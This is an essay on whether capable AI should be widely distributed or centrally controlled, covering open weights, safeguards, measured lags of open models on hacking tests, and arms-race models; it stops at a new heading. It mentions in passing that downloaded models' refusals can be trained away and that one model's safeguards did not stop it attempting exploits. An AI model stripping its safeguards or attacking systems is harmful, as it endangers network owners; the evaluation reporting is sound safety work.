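# AI in everyone's hands or under one controller: arms races, self-chosen safeguards and concentrated power

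## The two worlds and the argument between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets one person do work that used to take a team, including harmful work such as breaking into computer networks. This raises the question of whether billions of people should each be able to run capable AI and set its limits themselves, or whether one party should decide who may use it and how. Some people who study the subject expect widespread access to end in an arms race that no defence can keep up with, so they want one party in control. Others think that giving one party so much control is more dangerous.

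In a *distributed world*, very many people and organisations each run capable AI and set its safeguards themselves. A *central controller* is a single party (a state, a company or an international body) that decides who may use the most capable AI and under what safeguards. The two lie towards opposite ends of a scale that runs from eight billion people having equal power to one party deciding everything. No society has ever been at either extreme. An intermediate world might have a hundred top systems. Most large governments would own one, as would some companies and a few very rich people, and everybody else would rent a version whose limits the owner had fixed. Power would probably be less equal than it is today, but the owners would watch one another and none would be strong enough to overrule the rest.

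### Building, access and enforcement

People who want to "centralise" AI can mean different things, and some mean centralising who builds it. Training a model at the *frontier* (the most capable models that exist at a given time) costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it, and a government could cut the number to one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines that case for the United States, with the government merging all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, into a single project under its direct control. The paper places this at the extreme end of a range of possible state interventions. Building could also become less centralised. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe training methods that need little communication between computers,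 which would let a community of volunteers pool scattered machines. They warn that capabilities could then spread further and that authorities would find training runs harder to detect or shut down, but they also count less concentrated power among the possible benefits.

Access to AI is a separate question from how many builders there are. A single builder could sell to everyone, and a law could require a dozen rival builders to serve only licensed customers.

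Enforcement means stopping people from building or running powerful AI outside the rules. A company with the best model controls access only to that model, and its control lasts only as long as its lead unless the company, or a state behind it, can keep others from catching up. A central controller therefore needs power over access and power to enforce, though it could let others build the AI.

### Open weights, hosted models and safeguards

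An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters or "weights", which developers adjust during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. When a developer publishes them, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers and users send it requests, so the provider can monitor, limit or withdraw its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides models more finely into seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use.

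The choice between open and hosted matters because it affects safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting access, or testing it before use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of frontier closed models often combine special training with automatic content filters and enforcement of their terms of use. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters, where the developer can't monitor its use. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove them with further training, and that a developer cannot make people install a fix.

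Users gain independence in exchange. They can study the model, adapt it to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power as a benefit of open weights, and warns that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their makers kept the weights closed.

The number of users is therefore a poor measure of where a society sits on the scale. A billion people using one company's hosted chatbot, under safeguards the company chooses, are closer to central control than ten thousand hobbyists who each run an open-weight model at home.

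### Why obedient AI does not settle the matter

Much safety research tries to make AI do what its operator wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he called this "intent alignment". The definition concerns only the AI's motive. In Christiano's example, an assistant that goes out to buy apples for someone who really prefers oranges still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the person wanted. *Intent-aligned AI* is AI that does what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. For example, it will try to help an operator who wants to poison someone.

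Making every AI intent-aligned would remove one large danger, AI pursuing aims nobody gave it, but would leave the dispute over control largely unchanged. In a distributed world, some operators are murderous and many more are careless. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, fears that putting obedient AI in ever more hands would still end in disaster. Under a central controller, obedient AI would serve whatever the controller wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe, even where the technology behaves as its operators intend. On its account, much depends on whether power-holders have to answer for their decisions and whether other people can contest them.

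### Where the dispute began

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a billion dollars in pledges. Its founding statement, as it now reads on the company's site, says AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day of the announcement with the more cautious wording "as is possible safely", which also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

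The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether they would be empowering some "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and that their collective strength contains the bad ones. He thought many AIs would likely stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried instead about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or the wrong person gained control of it.

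The blogger Scott Alexander quoted that exchange within the week and thought it missed the danger. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) begins with a fable in which a far-sighted elite in the 1920s fears that one nation will corner the world's uranium. They invent an atomic bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household, but a bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere. Alexander argued that Altman and Musk had prepared for malice and overlooked carelessness. He asked readers to forget Dr. Evil and picture a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. If Dr. Good publishes her work as she goes, he can also use her research instead of doing his own.

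On this view, openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development. Alexander granted that openness would stop anyone from exploiting sole possession of AI, but he thought this benefit applied to a world in which AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. He assumed instead that there would be a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to far beyond human ability in about a month, and that powerful AI would be very hard to control without long preparation. He knew that both assumptions were contestable. He was also fairly relaxed about monopoly, arguing that Microsoft had once looked unstoppable, that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that even a world ruled by Google would be far less bad than extinction.

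Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of this. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and explained that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement among safety researchers too and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

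In August 2026, Altman was still warning that AI might end up under the control of a handful of companies or people, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. Alexander has moved further, and in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) he calls himself neutral on open-weight models, though he doubts that they can last. He says that he and other early critics knew nothing about the role of computing power and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have made every holder of an open model a frontier laboratory. In fact, people who download a model can use it but cannot push it past the frontier.

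### The argument in six premises

The case for a central controller now rests on carelessness, which Alexander raised, and malice, which Levy asked about. It no longer requires a hard takeoff or disobedient AI. The argument is as follows.

1. Capability reaches very many people, and nobody can recall it.
2. When holders choose their safeguards separately, the safeguards come out too weak.
3. One holder without safeguards can do vast harm.
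4. Defence cannot keep up.
5. A central controller could prevent this.
6. The controller's own dangers are smaller than the dangers it removes.

Control of the most capable AI should therefore rest with one party. Premises 1 to 4 are a forecast about the distributed world, and premises 5 and 6 are reasons to accept single control as the remedy. How the conclusion changes depends on which premise is false.

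If capability does not spread, contrary to premise 1, frontier AI stays in a few data centres and the task shrinks to governing a handful of organisations. Power would then already be concentrated, with the dangers that brings. Premise 1 also requires *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from those who had it first to everyone else, to be irreversible, which may not hold. If diffusion happened only through hosted models, billions of people could have the capability and providers could still withdraw it.

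Premise 2 depends on *externalities*, the harms or benefits of someone's choice that fall on other people. A holder who skips a safeguard saves its full cost but bears only a small part of the risk. Everyone may then end up badly protected in an *equilibrium*, where no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Perhaps people would choose better, or liability law would make them. Carelessness would then no longer be the main worry, but malice would remain. If one person in a million deliberately removed every safeguard, a world of eight billion holders would contain 8,000 such people.

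If each of them could do only limited harm, premise 3 is false, and AI is like other tools whose misuse police, courts and insurers can handle. Societies could survive accidents and learn from them. Alexander now relies on a weaker version of this argument. He thinks vast harm may become possible, but smaller harm will probably come first, and governments will clamp down after the first shock. He concedes that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first as a warning.

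The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to do harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. If defence is easy enough, premise 4 fails, because most attacks fail and each new holder of AI is more likely to be a defender than an attacker. Altman was counting on something like this in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to bring it about by speeding up defensive technology.

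A controller that cannot control (premise 5) may be worse than none. If forbidden models leak, a rival state stays out, or volunteers train their own, law-abiding people lose tools they might have used to defend themselves, while everyone else keeps theirs. Alexander reports that supporters of open weights have a slogan for this, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Premise 5 is also in tension with premise 1. The more capability has already spread beyond recall, the less there is left to control, so the argument works only as a forecast of what will happen without a controller, and only until too much capability has spread.

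Many opponents focus their objections on premise 6, including some who find the distributed world frightening. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, favours open, decentralised AGI but admits that people could take the shared system and retrain it to replace its beneficial goals with selfish or nasty ones. He still considers the weaknesses of central control much worse. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to researchers needing permission from a few people at private companies to reach the frontier, partly because he thinks safety comes from correcting errors and so needs many able people looking for them. If premise 6 is false, the remaining options are something short of a single controller or living with part of the risk. Evidence for premise 3 is also to some extent evidence against premise 6, because the more harm one person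 could do with AI, the more a controller of all of it could do.

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they compare a single controller only with no control at all. A few governments that jointly license builders, or several companies under outside inspection, might prevent the same catastrophes with less risk of tyranny. The case for a single controller must also assume that no such arrangement would do as well.

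## How fast capable AI spreads, and to whom

The case for a central controller starts from the claim that capable AI will reach very many people and that nobody will be able to take it back. A new model can go through four stages: the developer announces it, sells hosted access, and may publish the weights, and then people have to get it working on machines they control. Many models stop at hosted access.

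Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, went through the first three stages in eleven days. Moonshot opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models, reported that selected partners had begun testing deployment. Moonshot could have cancelled the release or cut off any customer until 27 July, but after that it had no control over anyone with a copy.

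Developers can announce open models well before they release them. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its September ranking for models whose developers have promised the weights but not yet released them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers. A human expert would need about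 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over.

GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

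The open models were also cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The $1.19 bought weaker performance, since V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than a second-rank closed model seven months older. But on narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus $12.50. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. Even with the largest increase, V4-Pro would cost about a tenth as much as Opus 4.5 on those tasks.

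These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it above GLM-5.2 and well below the frontier. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, though in one of its ten attempts it took over the whole network. The institutes also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.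 The worst an attacker can do with such a flaw is run their own code on the victim's machine. The best closed models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 managed it for none, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures for AI in general, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from many benchmarks. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

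The lag depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has been growing since. Ergo's weights were only two days old on 3 December, so its lag had grown from 175 days to 177. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case these numbers understate how long capability takes to spread beyond the laboratory that first has it.

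### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out, yet it could not do the hardest task in the browser test at all. Closed models may have a longer lead in hacking than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first among open models on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still put the best open model 6-7 months behind. Mozilla estimates a lag of about four months in general ability, using two different sets of data.

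It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a trend line through the gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date, though he did not believe the forecast. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka took measurements on a related index on the day of the forecast and found a gap of three months.

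Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap is better described by a repeating cycle than by a single trend line. In each cycle, one laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, rivals work out the method, and the gap closes until the next advance. They count three such cycles since 2022 and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each as in the one before. Raschka's figures are consistent with this pattern, but they show that it is a poor guide to the gap on any given day. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, a smaller gap than Kimi K3's two years later.

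High scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful. DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 and was 130 days behind on Raschka's index, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do such work, including many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune.

With these reservations, an AI capability that only a few companies can offer in January is likely to be available for public download by the summer. Defenders with early access have roughly that long to prepare.

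### Cheaper computing also helps the leaders

Capability would spread even if every developer kept its weights secret, because training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give these figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and ask who gains from falling training costs. They build on *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, in which Tucker and colleagues (2020) asked who gains from methods that need less data.

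A developer who spends an amount *i* on computation for training gets a model with performance *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* describes how well the chips and methods available at the time turn money into performance. As chips and methods improve, *f*(*i*) rises for any given *i*. Each year, a fixed level of performance therefore costs less, which the paper calls the access effect, and a fixed budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect.

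If, for illustration, the cost of training a model to any given level of capability halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, which a small business could afford. But a laboratory that kept spending $100 million would by then have a model that would cost about $100 billion to train today, so the small business would reach today's frontier and still be far behind the laboratory.

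In practice the leaders do better than that, because their budgets grow. Pilz and colleagues cite a training cost of $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about either for GPT-4, so smaller developers no longer get each improvement in methods as soon as the leaders do.

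How this affects the first premise depends on the kind of harm. If a dangerous task needs a fixed level of ability, more and more people will reach that level, and it doesn't help that someone else is further ahead. If an attacker has to outwit a defender who also uses AI, the leaders' advantage could protect everyone, provided they use it for defence. That advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives anyone much of a lead. If a dangerous skill had a low ceiling, leaders and followers would end up equally good at it.

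### Four routes out of the laboratory

Publishing a capable model's weights is the only way to give the general public direct access to it. Anyone, including a hobbyist, can then get for free a model that took a large company's budget to train.

Developers can also copy from a stronger model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, without access to its weights. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* describes the public dispute over distillation involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as part of a wider change in how governments contest AI. A provider that detects distillation can cut off the copier's access, but it cannot take back answers it has already given.

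Capable AI can spread without the developer's cooperation if someone steals it. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try. A thief gets the complete model and can remove its safeguards. But a state that steals a rival's best model has good reason to keep it to itself, so theft may add only one more holder.

The last route is independent development, in which a rival builds a capable model through its own research, often with help from people who have moved from other developers. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells hosted models that compete with open ones, but a ban on publishing weights would indeed do nothing about such a model.

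If developers stopped publishing, then, capable AI would still reach more companies and governments. It would reach the public mainly as a hosted service.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy the file and run it on a computer with no internet connection. To withdraw a published model, its developer would have to find every copy, but neither the developer nor a regulator can see where the copies went (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). People also modify the weights and publish the results. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication and looks for other points at which governments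 could still act.

Licences restore a little control over people who care about the law. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists some recent conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million, and the licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Courts have hardly tested such terms, and the terms would not deter a criminal with a private copy.

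So the premise's claim about recall is true of any published model, but this doesn't mean that developers must publish later models too. An old model also becomes less impressive as newer ones surpass it, though it may remain just as dangerous.

### From download to use

People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes its design as 896 "experts", small sub-networks of which 16 work on any given fragment of text. Using only 16 at a time saves computation, but the machine still needs quick access to all 896. The download is 1.56 terabytes, about fifty times the memory of a good laptop, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which are specialised AI chips, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

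A determined user could run the model on fewer than 64 accelerators. Northflank, a cloud company, notes that 64 is the recommendation for production, meaning a service with real customers, and that Moonshot gave no minimum. The chipmaker AMD has worked out how to fit the model on eight of its data-centre accelerators. That is still far more hardware than a home computer has, but a university department, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal gang could afford it.

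An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced Chinese weights changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to use them on a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. His employer gains from publishing, and his argument covers only harm that requires large-scale use. AISI's run with GLM-5.2, which cost $46, shows that a single attempt to break into a company's network doesn't require that scale.

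People without the hardware can also pay a host to run the model. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that is twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March. Much of the use of open-weight models therefore goes through hosts, which can monitor it and turn customers away. But a customer whom one host turns away can try another, which is impossible with a model that only its developer offers.

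Smaller models avoid the problem. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open models run on a personal device. Smaller models are weaker, though. In Mozilla's September figures, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. These limits are also easing. The price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months.

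### Who sets the safeguards today

More than a billion people use hosted AI, and the provider sets the safeguards, including those for the hosted personal agents that now send email and buy things for their users. Far fewer people run their own model, which even professional developers find difficult. In the survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure.

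Billions of people choosing their own safeguards is therefore still a forecast. Today a handful of companies choose for nearly everyone, while a minority with skill and money can choose for themselves. That minority matters most for the danger from malice, because someone who wants a model without safeguards has a reason to make the effort. The worry about general carelessness depends more on ordinary users, most of whom for now cannot remove a safeguard even if they want to.

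### Whether developers will keep publishing

Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so their spread depends a good deal on Beijing. Chinese developers have had solid reasons to publish their weights. Cheung and Wang describe China as short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had 5% of America's and was two years behind because of it. Published weights let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to those models. They also win over foreign customers who would not trust a Chinese hosted service. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that the attention from publishing helps startups attract investors and staff.

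Access to China's most advanced models may be narrowing. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through websites, apps and other hosted services. That would push developers towards hosted access, which they can withdraw. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, CNAS read the draft as a possible turn away from open weights.

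The draft still leaves room for open releases. It promises simpler licences for open-source exports and excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Some American companies are moving towards open release. Mozilla records that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. If Chinese developers did stop releasing open models, their existing ones would stay in circulation but fall further behind the frontier. The leading open models would then be American, and on Raschka's December figures the lag between open models and the frontier would roughly double, from three months to six.

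## What an arms race among many parties is, and when it runs away

Much of the fear about many parties having capable AI is about what they would do to one another. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes an arms race as an enduring rivalry in which hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. The rivals need not hold the same weapons. Castle builders once raced against makers of siege equipment, and biologists use the term when foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape. Attackers who use AI to find flaws in software are in a similar race with defenders who use it to fix them.

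People also say "arms race" when they mean a race to build a technology first. The main danger in that kind of race is that developers skip safety work to finish sooner, as Alexander's Dr. Amoral does. It ends when someone builds the technology, while an actual arms race can go on long after everyone has it. In ordinary competition, a company may lose customers to a successful rival, but the rival's success doesn't expose it to attack. The contest between American and Chinese AI developers mixes all three, and the essays in the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) question whether "arms race" is a good name for it.

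### The security dilemma

Parties can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that this happens because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain in turn saw it as a threat. In a town with police, by contrast, people can put bars on their windows without alarming their law-abiding neighbors.

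Jervis argues that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell defensive arms from offensive ones. In the worst case, where both are true, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first in a crisis. European leaders believed they were in roughly this position in 1914, although the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence. If attack is easier but offensive arms are recognisable, victims get some warning of aggression. If defence is easier but arms look alike, which Jervis thinks describes most of history, states can usually protect themselves without frightening each other much. States are safest when defence is easier and defensive arms are recognisable.

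AI does badly on recognisability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. This distinction between civilian and military differs slightly from Jervis's between defence and attack, since an army can use AI purely for defence and a criminal can attack with a civilian model. But a general model fails Jervis's test too, because the skill that finds a flaw in a program is equally useful for fixing it and for exploiting it. A neighbour's download of a strong model therefore doesn't show whether the neighbour intends to defend or attack.

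Narrower products are easier to recognise as defensive. A spam filter cannot break into anything, and neither can a backup that lets a hospital keep working after an attack. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That might work for a few governments' weapons, but it would do little about private copies of open-weight models. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006), even recognisable defensive arms do not show that a state is peaceful when defence has the advantage, because every state then adopts them.

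### Richardson's equations

The security dilemma explains why rivals start to arm but not whether they ever stop. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to answer that with a pair of equations. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two nations, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of the upper equation is the speed at which the *x* nation's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the other nation's arms, and a larger *k* means a stronger reaction. The term *ax* stands for expense and fatigue, which slow a nation's arming more as its own arsenal grows. The constant *g* stands for grievance, which makes a nation arm even against an unarmed neighbour, or for contentment if *g* is negative. In the lower equation, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the other nation.

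The race settles at a fixed level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, as the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show. Suppose one nation permanently adds one unit of arms. The other will eventually add *l*/*b* units in response, because at that point the added fatigue balances the added fear. The first nation will respond to each of those units with *k*/*a* of its own, so its original unit leads it to add another *kl*/*ab* units. Each round of reactions is smaller than the last if *kl*/*ab* is less than one, so the race settles, but each round is bigger if it is more than one.

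Grievance does not appear in this condition, so two contented nations can still end up in a runaway arms race if they react strongly enough and already have enough arms to frighten each other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggression was really defensiveness. The condition also fits Jervis's point about cost. If a state can cancel out a dollar of its enemy's offensive arms with less than a dollar of defence, each reaction is smaller than whatever provoked it, which means *k* and *l* are lower.

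Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The line he fitted to the data implied that spending of about £195 million would have stayed constant. He thought goodwill between the alliances would have been just enough to offset that amount. The excess over it more than doubled every year, from about £4 million in 1909 to £94 million in 1913.

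The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points. Smith adds that budgets can also grow exponentially without any reaction to a rival, for domestic reasons such as the influence of an arms industry. He finds limited evidence that later military spending followed stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are more useful for working out which assumptions make a race run away than for predicting one.

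### From two parties to billions

Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, gives a condition for any number of nations to settle. It becomes simple if there are *n* identical nations and each reacts with strength *k* to the sum of the others' arms. Each then faces *n* − 1 rivals that are as well armed as itself:

d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*n* − 1)*x* − *ax* + *g*

The race settles only if *a* is greater than *k*(*n* − 1). Every new party gives the others one more rival to react to, while their own restraint stays the same. If *k* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5, a race among five parties settles because *k*(*n* − 1) is 0.4, but a race among seven doesn't because it is 0.6. Any two of those seven would settle if they were alone. Smith mentions that three nations can likewise be unstable together even if each pair would be stable.

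Now suppose that each party reacts to the average of the others' arms instead of the sum. The average of *n* − 1 identical arsenals is just *x*, so the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *kx* − *ax* + *g*

and the race settles whenever *a* is greater than *k*. The number of parties has dropped out. The table compares the two assumptions with the same *k* and *a*, measured per year, and a grievance of one unit a year.

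| Number of parties | Each reacts to the sum | Each reacts to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | settles at 2.5 units each | settles at 2.5 units each |
| 5 | settles at 10 units each | settles at 2.5 units each |
| 6 | grows by one unit a year for ever | settles at 2.5 units each |
| 7 | ends up doubling about every 7 years | settles at 2.5 units each |
| 100 | ends up doubling about every 27 days | settles at 2.5 units each |

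Whether the sum or the average is more realistic depends on how attacks combine. If a hundred attackers each send a swarm of drones, or flood the same website with traffic, the victim needs about a hundred times the capacity to cope, which is a reason to react to the sum. But a software patch keeps out everyone who would have used the flaw it fixes, so a defender mostly has to keep up with the most skilful attacker. If the parties are identical, the most skilful is the same as the average. If they differ, adding more of them still matters somewhat, because an exceptional attacker becomes more likely. Britain followed a rule in between before the First World War, when it aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If everyone followed that rule, the race would settle when *a* was greater than 2*k*, however many small navies there were.

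Alliances help too. Richardson assumed that allies stop arming against each other, and Šiljak proves that on this assumption an alliance can never destabilise a stable race. It can also make an unstable race stable. If the seven parties in the example formed rival blocs of three and four, *a* would need to exceed only about 0.35 instead of 0.6, so the race would settle. The benefit would shrink if outsiders reacted more strongly to the blocs than to the separate members.

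If each of eight billion people reacted to the sum of everyone else's arms, the model would give a growth rate too large to be meaningful. Nobody arms against all of humanity, and most citizens of a country with a working police force don't arm against their neighbours. In Richardson's terms, the police put all citizens in one large alliance and bring *k* close to zero. The police can do this because they are stronger than almost any citizen and can often find out who committed a crime. A large number of AI holders is therefore not enough to cause an arms race.

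If the police could no longer protect people, though, individuals would be in a worse position than states. Jervis points out that people are easy to kill, whereas a nation can survive a lot of damage and so can wait to see what a rival does. He expects a world of small states to suffer more from the lack of a ruler than a world of large ones, and a world of individuals would presumably suffer even more. So the prediction that billions of people will race depends on AI making some of them too strong for the police to stop or too hard to trace. For now, the providers of hosted models do some of the policing.

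### A hundred holders of self-improving AI

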